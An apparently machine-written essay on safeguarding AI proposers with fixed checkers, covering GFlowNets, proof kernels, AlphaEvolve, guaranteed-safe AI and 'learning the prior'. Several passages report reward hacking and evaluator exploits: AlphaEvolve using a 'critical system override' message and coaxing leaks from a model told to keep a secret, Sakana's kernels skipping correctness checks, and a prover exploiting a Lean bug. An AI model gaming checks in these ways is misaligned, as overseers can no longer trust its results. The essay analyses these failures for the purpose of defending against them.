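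A more direct safeguard is to mix the network's proposals with others. *Simulation-based inference for gravitational-wave cosmology* (2026) takes 60% of its proposals from a network, 30% from a widened version of the same network and 10% uniformly from the range that the prior allows. Splitting a uniform 10% equally between the two pump theories would raise the probability of B to at least 5%, and 100 draws would then miss it at most 0.6% of the time. This works for two theories or a few physical quantities, but the same 10% spread over all 10^30 theories of 100 bits gives each one a probability of about 10^−31. In a rich format, coverage therefore depends on the network's ability to find the right regions.

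### Networks that learn to build theories

All these corrections need a score that the system can calculate. If there is no such score, or no time to calculate it, the system can use a network's samples without correction. The 2025 design by Bengio and colleagues used its theory-generating network this way. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, is trained to produce each theory with a frequency proportional to its score.

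Deleu, Góis and colleagues applied the method to causal graphs in *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022). The graphs represent statistical dependencies, which are causal only under further assumptions. Each theory is a graph whose arrows between variables never form a loop. The network starts with no arrows and adds them one at a time until it stops. A formula gives the reward for stopping at graph G, which is the prior times the likelihood, R(G) = P(G) · P(D | G).

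One can picture water flowing from the empty graph through all possible constructions. At each graph G, an amount equal to its reward, R(G), drains away and the rest flows on to larger graphs. If the inflow at every graph equals the outflow plus the drain, a builder that chooses each step in proportion to the flow stops at each graph with probability proportional to its reward. For example, with two variables, X and Y, the rewards might be 1 for no arrow, 2 for X → Y and 1 for Y → X. Four units of water then enter at the empty graph, so the builder should stop there with probability ¼, add X → Y with probability ½ and add Y → X with probability ¼.

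Deleu and colleagues trained their network on an equivalent condition for each pair of graphs G and G′, where G′ has one more arrow:

R(G′) · P_B(G | G′) · P(stop | G) = R(G) · P(G′ | G) · P(stop | G′)

Here P_B is a fixed rule for undoing steps, such as removing any arrow with equal probability. The loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. The likelihood formula therefore affects training only through R(G′) / R(G). A tilt in the scores would change this ratio, as it does the Metropolis-Hastings ratio, so a perfectly trained GFlowNet would reproduce the tilted posterior.

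In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A theory-building network is a policy in which the situation is the unfinished theory, the actions are the possible additions, and the reward comes at the end. Deleu and colleagues point out that a GFlowNet has the structure of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential choice. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which aims to maximise the reward, a GFlowNet aims to sample in proportion to it.

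Being a policy in this sense doesn't make the builder network dangerous, because its actions only add arrows to a graph and, when the reward is a formula, nothing outside the graph can affect its training. Caution is warranted when another network supplies the reward, because the builder is then trained against a learned scorer, and researchers observe reward hacking in that setting. Sampling in proportion to the reward reduces the pressure to find a single overrated theory, but overrated theories still become more frequent.

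When the theories are graphs, a fixed check before every step blocks any arrow that would close a loop. The network therefore cannot produce an invalid theory, but no similar check ensures that its probabilities are right.

### How good the learned probabilities are

Deleu and colleagues tested their network on problems with five variables, which have only 29,281 valid graphs, few enough to compute the exact posterior. For 20 randomly generated problems with 100 data points each, they scored every graph and compared the exact probability of each arrow with its frequency in the network's samples. The two were strongly correlated.

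Agreement was weaker on a harder problem, which used 5,400 measurements of proteins in human immune cells under nine experimental conditions. The researchers measured how well each method's arrow probabilities matched a reference graph from earlier biological work, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The exact posterior scored 0.816, the GFlowNet 0.700 and a Metropolis-Hastings-type sampler 0.665. The sampler has a theoretical guarantee that the GFlowNet lacks, but it presumably did worse because it hadn't run for long enough. The researchers report that the GFlowNet has difficulties as the dataset grows.

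In theory, a GFlowNet samples correctly if its training covers every possible step and reaches the lowest possible loss, a result that *Trajectory balance* (2022) restates for several versions of the method. In *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training*, Shen, Bengio and colleagues (2023) found it unclear how well the networks perform with realistic resources. More computing power may not always help. In *When do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) studied GFlowNets built from graph neural networks, a common design for graph data. Such networks cannot tell certain graphs apart, which limits the posteriors these GFlowNets can represent.

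Neural posterior estimation without the correction step has a longer record of tests. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) tested it and six other methods that infer a simulator's settings from its output. The seven test problems included an epidemic on a grid, a predator and its prey, and merging black holes. The methods learned from between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

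The test repeatedly draws settings from the prior, simulates data from them and uses the method to find the smallest region that should contain the true settings with, say, 90% probability. If the region contains them in fewer than 90% of the repetitions, the method is overconfident. (Statisticians call the measured percentage expected coverage, which is different from a proposer's coverage.) For methods that train one network for all possible data, the researchers used at least 5,000 fresh simulations per test.

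Every method was overconfident on at least one problem, most often after learning from few simulations, though many simulations didn't guarantee good results. Averaging the posteriors of five separately trained networks made them more cautious than a typical single network, but some averages were still overconfident. Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is worse than excessive caution because it rules out explanations that may be true. Overconfidence is worse in a guardrail for the same reason.

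*OneFlowSBI* (2026) shows the same weakness. Its model was trained on 30,000 simulations per task and then tested on 1,000 new cases. The posteriors were well calibrated on most tasks but clearly overconfident on one, where 92 of the simulated measurements were pure noise.

*Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Regier, 2026) attributes part of the problem to the training objective, which rewards a network for putting as much probability as possible on the settings in its training set. A flexible network can do this without limit, so its posteriors become too narrow. Regier instead estimates the spread from the errors that the network predicting the centre makes on examples it has not seen. This typically improved calibration, especially in problems with many dimensions and few simulations.

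### What calibration tests miss

A calibration test checks an average over many cases, so a network can pass without being right in any of them. Hermans and colleagues note that a method passes perfectly if it ignores the data and always returns the prior. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) adds that biases for different data can cancel. The outcome-dependent biases of hidden agency could cancel in this way.

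One stricter test picks random reference points and checks the probability in regions around them, which can reveal errors in the overall shape of a posterior that tests of one quantity at a time miss. But *Coverage is not enough* (2026) warns that a finite number of simulations and reference points limits this test too. Another kind, the local test, checks the posterior for one particular data set and would be better at finding biases that cancel out in other tests. Local tests need more simulations, however, and the review *Machine Learning Techniques for Astrophysics and Cosmology* (2026) cautions that this may make them impractical in realistic cases.

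All of these tests also need a simulator that produces data along with the correct explanation. That would mean, for the pumps, knowing the real cause of failure in many comparable factories.

### Searching for missing theories

If the score is computable, one can search for omitted theories directly. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (Xu, 2026) studied networks that learn to sample from a known score function with several separate peaks, or modes. Missing some of the modes is called mode collapse, and it is the same failure as omitting theory B. In one demonstration, a sampler reproduced one of eight peaks and ignored the rest. Its efficiency was about 0.99, although it missed 87% of the probability. Networks that collapsed on their own during training covered two of the eight peaks, with efficiencies between 0.91 and 0.97.

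Xu distinguishes missing a peak from finding it but giving it the wrong share of the samples. The effective sample size reacts to wrong shares but not to missing peaks. Another common check, which compares the sampler's estimate of the total score over all possibilities with an independent estimate, detects missing peaks but not wrong shares. In two training runs of one type of network on the same problem, one run reached only one of 32 peaks and the other reached all 32 in the wrong proportions. Each run misplaced about 56% of the probability.

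Xu's own check detects both. It searches uphill from many random points, estimates how much probability belongs to each peak it finds, and compares this with the sampler's output. On two of the three test problems, it estimated the missing share of probability to within about 0.001, using 2.7% of the compute needed to train the sampler. The third problem needed a longer search, which used about 10%.

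The check can miss peaks too. Xu proves that no method that evaluates the score at finitely many points can guarantee that no peak is missing, because another narrow peak could always lie between the points. A check with R searches is likely to miss a peak that fewer than one search in R finds. For a cluster of 13 atoms with around 1,500 stable arrangements, 6,000 searches found fewer than 450. A proposer could also hide a theory this way by omitting only theories that are hard to find.

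The uphill search needs a score that changes smoothly, so it doesn't carry over directly to programs or sentences, where changing one symbol can change the score abruptly. It also uses the score as its standard of correctness. If the score skews the posterior, a sampler that reproduces the skewed posterior accurately would pass, while one that gives theory B its proper share would appear to be wrong.

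## Program search and proof search with fixed checkers

In mathematics and programming, fixed code with no learned parts can often do the scorer's job exactly. A network proposes proofs or programs, and the code checks each one. The proposer needs even less supervision than in importance sampling, because the system needs only one valid proof and doesn't average over candidates. If the network never finds a valid proof, the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one.

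### Proof kernels

A proof assistant is software for writing mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. AI researchers often use one called Lean. People and networks can write Lean proofs with high-level commands, some of which run long automatic searches. Lean translates the result into a chain of steps that each apply one of a few logical rules to earlier results. A small component, the kernel, then checks every step and rejects the proof if any is wrong.

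Everything outside the kernel can therefore be unreliable. If a search has a bug or a network guesses wildly, the kernel rejects the proof. Even a network with hidden agency can't get a false step past a sound kernel, so a theorem it proves is as certain as one proved by a careful mathematician. Experts can concentrate on the kernel, which is small enough to examine line by line.

### What the kernel leaves unchecked

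The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it doesn't check whether the statement matches what its writer meant. Suppose an engineer wants a proof that a reactor never exceeds its temperature limit. She defines the safety margin as the limit minus the temperature and asks for a proof that the margin is never below zero. If she has declared both quantities as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean replaces every negative difference with zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The margin is then never below zero, however hot the reactor gets. A network can prove this easily, and the kernel will correctly accept the proof.

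Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for such mistakes in five collections of problems that researchers use to test AI provers. Their automatic checkers went through 13 versions of the collections, about 10,000 problems with many duplicates, and raised 4,833 warnings, 796 of them about subtraction of natural numbers. In 398 cases the checkers could prove that something was wrong. Some theorems had counterexamples, for instance, and others had assumptions that contradicted each other. (Anything follows from a contradiction, so a theorem of this kind is easy to prove and means nothing.)

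A mistake in a formal statement can also go unnoticed until a network exploits it. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 from a list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, this version was weaker than the statement Erdős intended, and the error came to light only because the proof was trivial.

The kernel also does not influence which theorems a network attempts. In the pump example, a network could prove that the risk of overheating is 0.02 under theory A and never attempt the corresponding theorem for theory B, under which the risk is 0.40. Every theorem it delivered would be true, but a reader who saw only those theorems would release the action.

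### DreamCoder

Program search applies the same division of labour to theories that explain data. *DreamCoder* (2020) describes an early system that learned to write short programs from examples. If the input 1, 2, 3 should give 2, 4, 6, "double each number" is a possible program, but "add one to each number" isn't.

DreamCoder has a library of program parts, which determines the prior of every program that the parts can form. A neural network takes the examples as input and estimates which programs are likely to solve the task. The system then runs the programs in the order of these estimates and calculates the probability each one gives the examples. The network affects only the order in which the system tries programs, not this calculation.

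But the search stops at some point, so programs far enough down the queue never run. *Bayesian Program Learning by Decompiling Amortized Knowledge* (2023) explains that the system uses the programs it has found to improve its library, then uses the library to train the network. The programs the network finds therefore affect the prior in later rounds. If the search keeps missing programs of one type, that type could look less plausible, even though the likelihoods remain exact.

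### One round of AlphaEvolve

Newer systems use a language model as the proposer. FunSearch, from Google DeepMind, evolved a single function of up to 20 lines, usually with millions of samples from a small model. Its successor AlphaEvolve evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines and needs only thousands of samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems.

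One of these came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on an n by n grid, without overlaps, so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered.

1. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, together with the user's advice and the tilings that the programs produced for small grids.
2. The language model writes a changed version of the program.
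3. The evaluator, which is fixed code, runs the new program on grids of many sizes and collects the tilings.
4. It scores each tiling. The score is the number of tiles plus a penalty, and lower is better. The penalty is infinite if tiles overlap. Otherwise it is the sum of |1 − u| over all rows and columns, where u is the number of bare squares in the row or column.
5. It averages the scores, after adjusting them for grid size, and stores the program. Programs with good averages go into later prompts.

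On a 4 by 4 grid, the best valid tiling has five tiles and scores 5. A single 3 by 3 tile in a corner leaves one bare square in each of three rows and four in the last row, and the same is true of the columns. Its penalty of 6 brings its score to 7, so the valid tiling ranks better.

The search found programs that were optimal for every grid whose size n is a perfect square. For n = 2025, the optimum is 2,112 tiles. The prompt asked for a program that works for all n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares, and performance on other grids was inconsistent.

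Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known solution for 23 of the 67 problems and matched it on 36. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) notes that once the checker is correct, the code that makes proposals can be anything from a fixed pattern to random trial and error. Mathematicians still have to design scores that reflect the mathematics they care about and prove that a pattern in the test cases holds in general.

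AlphaEvolve found a construction for the Kakeya problem in a finite version of three-dimensional space. The problem asks for the smallest set of points that contains a line in every direction. The evaluator had tested constructions on many large primes. A second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof for the general case, and a third, AlphaProof, turned it into a Lean proof that the kernel could check. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so Georgiev and colleagues had to check it by hand.

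### Loopholes in evaluators

They also observed a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited flaws in the evaluator instead of solving the problem. Some flaws arose because the evaluator checked a condition only at separate points when it had to hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative, an evaluator might check it at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. The function −sin²(100πx) would pass because it is zero at all these points, even though it is negative everywhere between them.

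The remedy is to design the evaluator so that any error counts against the candidate. If the function's slope is never steeper than L, its value can fall by at most 0.005 · L between a checked point and the middle of the gap to the next one. An evaluator that requires at least this value at every checked point can't pass a function that dips below zero. The researchers used a similar method for a puzzle about the largest object that fits around two corners of a corridor. They counted only the parts of the object that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout, which gave a guaranteed volume of 1.81, compared with their best estimate of 1.84.

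Evaluators that contain a language model are easier to exploit. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function, partly by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that knew it. The model was instructed not to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to begin its answer with words such as "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic", and the search came to favour programs that quickly got it to do this. The researchers then restricted the model to yes or no answers, which stopped the leaks, but many answers were still wrong.

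In another experiment, language models played guards in a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve soon found the correct strategy, but the strategy earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. AlphaEvolve eventually earned the full $110 by using a message with a "critical system override" that ordered the guard to tell the truth. The language model that wrote the programs had proposed this kind of attack in its comments.

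The best-known case involves kernels, which here means small programs for graphics processors, not proof kernels. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels. The company claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code, but outside tests failed to confirm the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces the full statement, in which the company credits a reader who had tested the kernels. Sakana AI then strengthened its evaluator and announced a revision of its paper.

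Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how this type of exploit can work. The evaluator computes the correct result and later reads the kernel's result from memory. A kernel that does nothing runs extremely fast, and it can pass if it is given the memory that still holds the correct result.

Proof checking has had a similar failure. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug in `apply?`, a command that looks for a known theorem that fits the current step. In rare circumstances, Lean reported success although its kernel had not checked a finished proof. The kernel's logic was sound, but the software around it had the bug. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a network trained by reinforcement learning with Lean's result as the reward, used the bug in at least three of its published proofs.

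Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, found more such proofs from the smaller version of this network. Lean users can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, which makes Lean assume the statement, and evaluators usually scan for the word. These proofs passed the scan but still depended on the assumption. Vamshi and Yang found them by listing every axiom behind each accepted proof. With 32 attempts per problem, they removed 4 proofs from simple repeated sampling and 11 from a tree search. With 128 attempts, they removed 8 and 19. They don't conclude that the tree search caused the difference.

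Developers now build defences against cheating into training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that learned to repair software. Its developers ran each repair in a separate environment, so that the model couldn't tamper with the tests, and deleted later versions of the code that might contain the solution. A second model also examined successful repairs, and any it judged to be cheats earned no reward. This second check may catch exploits nobody foresaw, but it makes a network part of the scorer again.

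Exploits are easier to see when researchers also evaluate results with a second evaluator that the search doesn't use. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* applies this to thousands of runs with three leading language models. The agents optimised code against visible tasks, and the researchers also evaluated the code on held-out tasks.

### Why search finds loopholes without a hidden goal

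None of these cases requires a network with aims of its own. The search keeps whatever scores well, and the evaluator can't distinguish a good solution from an exploit that gets the same score.

The chance of finding a bug in the evaluator also grows with the number of candidates. Suppose one program in 100,000 triggers a bug that gives it the best possible score. A search with 5,000 samples has about a 5% chance of finding such a program, while a search with a million samples will almost certainly find one, and later rounds will then build on it. A proposer that can analyze the evaluator's code needs far fewer samples.

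Selecting the highest-scoring candidate turns random scoring errors into a systematic overestimate. If the scores of 1,000 equally good candidates contain independent, normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by about 3.2 standard deviations on average.

A small mistake in the formula can make a search return a useless answer. In the tiling problem, suppose the programmer had given the penalty half its weight. A single tile that covers everything except the last row and the last column would then score n. The best valid tiling scores n + 2√n − 3 when n is a perfect square, which is higher, and therefore worse, from n = 4 onwards. For n = 2025, the useless tiling scores 2,025 and the correct one scores 2,112, so even a search that worked perfectly would return the useless one.

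In reinforcement learning, a stand-in for the true reward is hackable if some change in behaviour raises the stand-in while lowering the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two theorems about this that Skalse and others published in 2022. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously in all directions, the only unhackable stand-ins are those that rank all behaviours as the true reward does and those that give them all the same score. If there are only finitely many behaviours, other unhackable stand-ins exist under mild conditions.

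Hidden goals may still be harmful despite these results. A sound checker rejects false proofs whatever the network's reason for proposing them, but several proofs or programs may pass, and a network with a hidden goal can choose among them. The choice matters little for a graph or a tiling, but it matters more for software that people will use, because the software can meet every condition in the specification and still do something that the specification doesn't mention.

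### Safety proofs about world models

Some researchers want to use proofs to control what AI systems do in the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that each have three parts. A world model formally describes how the AI system and its surroundings behave, and a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm.

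A world model is a theory in a restricted format, and the verifier can produce a proof that a small kernel checks. An unrestricted network can search for the proof without weakening the guarantee. But the proof shows only what follows from the world model, so it gives no reason to prefer that model to another that fits the same data.

The proposal allows several world models, either as a set, where the bound has to hold in every model, or as a weighted distribution, where it has to hold for the weighted average. The two pump theories show how much this choice matters when a gatekeeper releases an action only with a proof that the risk of overheating is at most 0.05.

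| World models | Lowest risk bound that a proof can establish | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Theory A alone | 0.02 | released |
| A and B as a set | 0.40 | blocked |
| A and B with equal weights | 0.21 | blocked |
| A and B with a tilt of 3 nats towards A | 0.038 | released |

The proof is correct in every row, and leaving theory B out of the set turns the second row into the first.

Choosing the model that predicts best would not decide between A and B, since they agree on every record. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, also concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. Planning adds selection pressure, because a network searching for plans that are provably safe in the model can find plans whose danger isn't represented in the model. AlphaEvolve similarly found functions that were negative between the checked points. *Imperfect World Models are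 Exploitable* extends the first theorem about rewards to world models, but finds no counterpart to the reassuring second one.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to apply these ideas has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Its original plan, from early 2024, was to show that powerful AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should be deployed only behind gatekeepers.

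In November 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to develop the programme's machine-learning side. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. His successor, Nora Ammann, adds in a revised thesis of May 2026, in *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

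ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to produce formal models and proofs. According to its web page, eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software that contains AI agents. The projects may show how far AI can extend formal proof, but they won't test whether a gatekeeper can control a powerful AI system in the physical world.

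The new focus also makes it easier to choose a world model. For software, much of the model is the code and the rules of the programming language, which people wrote down precisely, so nobody has to infer them from data as they would for a failing pump. The hardware and the attackers' abilities remain uncertain. ARIA's current call for proposals therefore requires clearly stated assumptions and threat models, and a separate team will attack each verified system.

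There is some evidence that this approach works. In HACMS, an earlier programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

Dalrymple also argues that proofs give AI systems better feedback than tests do. A program can pass every test and still fail elsewhere, but a proof has to cover all cases, which makes reward hacking much harder. A proof would rule out a function that is negative between the checked points, but not the false safety margin, which holds in all cases because the statement itself is wrong.

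### Proponents' answers on the choice of model

Ammann accepts that trust is still needed. As AI does more of the proving, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people have to audit carefully. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A specification is usually far shorter than the proof, so people have much less to read.

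Experience with Lean suggests that the remaining work is difficult. The faulty statements in the test collections were mostly short, and their authors had published them. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked language models to look for mistakes in 92 problems, one leading model found 91% of the known errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Both models they tested were much better at noticing missing conditions than mistranslations of the original. World models of a power grid or a factory would be much longer, and there may be no agreed original to compare them with.

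Provers can help reviewers here. A surprisingly easy proof suggests that the statement is too weak, as with the Erdős problem. An engineer could also ask the prover to prove a claim that should be false, such as that the safety margin stays positive with all cooling switched off. If the kernel accepts a proof, the model or the specification is wrong.

The second answer is to use several models or a deliberately pessimistic one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that world models overestimate the range of possible effects where feasible. Ammann wants the modelling language to support both Bayesian weights and Knightian uncertainty, which is uncertainty without probabilities. For the pumps, a model might give the risk without the backup only as a range from 0.01 to 0.50. There would then be no proof that the risk is below 0.05, so the action would stay blocked even if nobody had thought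 of theory B. However, wide ranges also block many safe actions, so users will want to narrow them. If a network proposes the narrower range, its choice of model can again get the action released.

The third answer is to keep checking the model after deployment. A monitor compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and hands control to a simpler backup system if they disagree. While both pumps run, theory A's predictions are all correct and the monitor finds no disagreement. After the backup pump stops, the main pump's motor may start to overheat, contrary to theory A, and the monitor can switch the backup pump on again. This works if the warning comes early enough and the measurements include the motor's temperature.

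## Written theories judged by people and by language models

Fixed code can check a proof or run a program, but it can't tell how well a paragraph of English fits a set of records. If theories are ordinary text, the scorer and the answerer must be able to read, so they have to be people, who are slow, or language models, which may be biased.

### Learning the prior

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) proposed a way to base both jobs on human judgement. He starts from the idea that an ordinary neural network has a prior too, although nobody chose it. Many settings of the network's parameters fit the same data. Details of the training method determine which one training produces, and therefore how the network answers questions unlike those in its training data. Christiano would rather have this depend on people's sense of what is plausible.

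With a small data set, a person could read everything and then answer the new questions. With billions of records, nobody can. Christiano's substitute is a text z, a set of assumptions, rules and estimates that a person takes as given. The person judges how plausible z is on its face. Then, for one record at a time, the person judges how probable the recorded answer y to question x would be if z were true. A search looks for the text that maximises

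log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z)

with the sum running over all records. The first term is the log of the human prior and the second is the human log-likelihood, so the winner is the text with the highest posterior by human standards. People then answer new questions with z in hand, and a network learns to imitate them. The proposer can be anything, while the prior, the scorer and the answerer all depend on human judgement.

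The formula picks a single text, but Christiano meant that text to include statements of uncertainty, such as that a quantity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 2 and 3. The first term then penalizes departures from the human prior.

Suppose the search compares three pump theories. In the first, the cause is dirt; in the second, it is load; in the third, either is equally likely. All three fit the records equally well. If people consider the two causes equally plausible beforehand, each one-sided text incurs a penalty of log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the balanced text incurs none. The search then selects the balanced text and correctly estimates the risk at 0.21. But if the judge overrates the dirt text by more than 0.69 nats, the search selects that text and the estimate falls to 0.02. With a weighted average, it took a tilt of 2.46 nats to release the action. In this illustration, a search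 for the single best text is easier to mislead than an average.

### Huskies on snow

In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, explains it with an image classification example. Some people know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart. They have a set of labelled photos in which every husky stands on snow, and a new, unlabelled set in which some huskies stand on grass.

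Two written theories fit a set of labelled photos equally well. One describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf. The other says that a photo with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. A network could learn either rule, but people find the first far more plausible, even if they have never heard of huskies.

1. People rate how plausible various texts are, and a network learns to predict their ratings.
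2. People look at a photo together with a text and judge how probable each label is if the text is right. A second network learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search uses both networks to find the text with the highest total. As it moves on to new texts, people judge those as well and the networks train on the results.
4. People label a random sample of the new photos with the winning text in hand. A network learns to imitate them and labels the rest.

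People are bad at stating such probabilities directly, so Barnes would ask them which of two texts or labels is more likely and train the networks on the comparisons.

In the last step, the network only has to label photos from the same pool as its training examples. The people who read the text have to generalize from snow to grass. The text gets a low score if it doesn't help them predict the labels, whereas a network that attaches a written justification to its answer may have reached the answer in some other way.

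However, the prior counts only once, while the likelihood counts once for every photo. Suppose people consider the wolf text a thousand times more plausible than the snow text, a lead of 6.9 nats. With 10,000 photos, the snow text overtakes the wolf text if it fits each photo better by an average of only 0.0007 nats. Some mistaken labels that happen to correlate with snow could give it that advantage. In an interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes describes a more worrying version of this problem in ordinary training. A network that reasons about how its training data was produced can predict the mistakes too, so it fits the data better than one that honestly models the world.

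### Texts too large to read

A text that held everything an image network has learned would be extremely long. Barnes imagines a blind person who labels photos by following written instructions and would have to calculate the edges of objects from individual pixels. She finds it even less clear how a text could convey what a network has learned about protein folding. Christiano considered texts of trillions of words.

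Size is less of a problem for answering questions, because a person identifying one dog needs only the passages on similar dogs. The prior is harder to judge because it concerns the whole text. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a critical review, describes the difficulties. If a text makes 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% certain, the probability that all of them are true is about 0.00004. Real claims overlap, which can change the result enormously. The review repeats an example from the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in which a sentence about huskies turns into one about ripe tomatoes through many small changes. Each sentence nearly restates the one before, so the claims don't divide naturally into independent groups.

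A person who sees only a few claims at a time can also misjudge a text even when every probability is correct. For example, a text might make three claims about one roll of a four-sided die, "it shows 1 or 2", "it shows 1 or 3" and "it shows 2 or 3". Any two of them are true together with probability ¼, but all three are never true together. If the third claim is instead "it shows 1", any two are still true together with probability ¼, and so are all three. A judge who checks only pairs therefore can't distinguish a text that may be true from one that contradicts itself. According to the review, someone arguing dishonestly for the contradictory text could cite the pairs as evidence.

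Christiano and Barnes suggest remedies. Other models could help the judge, either by debating which passages matter or through amplification. In amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to models. A network could also store the text and produce only the parts somebody asks for.

Barnes's alternative replaces most of the text with a neural network and notes on what its parts do, such as "Neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". People would judge the network and the notes together. The notes could be wrong, since calling a snow detector a husky detector doesn't worsen predictions on the labelled photos. Barnes hopes people would assign a lower prior in such cases, because they would be suspicious of a husky detector that used no information about ears, tails or fur.

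In later comments on his post, Christiano moved towards this version. He wrote that z would probably have to look much like an ordinary network's weights to compete with that network. That loses most of the format's appeal, because people can't read weights. The scheme would then depend on interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network compute.

Neither post reports an experiment. Barnes calls imitative generalisation a research proposal, not yet an algorithm. She told AXRP that they had no version that seemed likely to work.

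### Networks in place of the human judges

Even if people could judge any text, they couldn't judge the millions that a search would cover, so networks that imitate them would give nearly all the scores. These networks can be accurate on average and still fail on the texts that matter.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, raised the problem of rare failures in the comments on Christiano's post. Suppose a network trains on N human answers, then answers 10N more questions from the same pool, and each time has a random 1 in 10N chance of giving a catastrophic answer. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no such answer in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that his method controls only the average quality of the answers and that rare failures need a separate solution. He also expected an image classifier trained with his method to remain vulnerable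 to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network.

The search for z makes such weaknesses more serious because it will tend to find texts that the imitating networks overrate, just as the program searches found loopholes in evaluators. Retraining the networks on the current texts corrects the errors that people notice, but it doesn't help with texts that mislead people too.

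Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suspected that z could end up containing patterns that mean nothing to people but improve the network's predictions. Christiano replied that the network is trained only to predict what a person would say after reading z, not to predict the records, so a pattern that doesn't affect the person shouldn't affect the network either. This is right if the network imitates people perfectly, but an imperfect imitation may respond to the pattern anyway, at least until people have judged enough texts that contain it.

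A short, readable text can also defeat the purpose if it just tells people to copy the output of a big neural network. People can follow that instruction easily, and it fits the records as well as the network does. Barnes told AXRP that the human prior would have to score such a text low enough that any text explaining part of what the network has learned would beat it. She found it unclear how to do this. People often have good reason to trust an instrument that has always been right, so a sensible judge might not lower the text's score by much.

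*Notes on Learning the Prior* doubts that the scheme would stop a network from learning goals of its own. The last step's protection depends on new questions being drawn at random from the same pool as the training questions. But real questions arrive later than the training data, and a network might learn to recognise that, or to tell when nobody can modify it any more.

### Rules in words, tests in code

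Some systems reduce the need for judges by writing each theory twice, once in words and once in code. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) describes one that models how people learn rules from examples. A language model proposes each rule in English and in Python. The prior favours short English descriptions, and the likelihood comes from running the Python on the examples. When a new example arrives, the language model revises some of the current rules, and the system recalculates the weight of every rule.

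The researchers compared the new system with people on 250 procedures for transforming lists of numbers. An earlier system without a language model had tried up to 500,000 programs for each new example. The new system tried five, and its successes and failures matched people's far more closely. The language model alone did not solve these tasks or behave like the human participants.

This suggests that testing with code helps, but the comparison doesn't isolate that effect, because the full system also keeps several rules at once and weights them by Bayes' rule. A controlled test would keep both of those features and change only what tests the rules.

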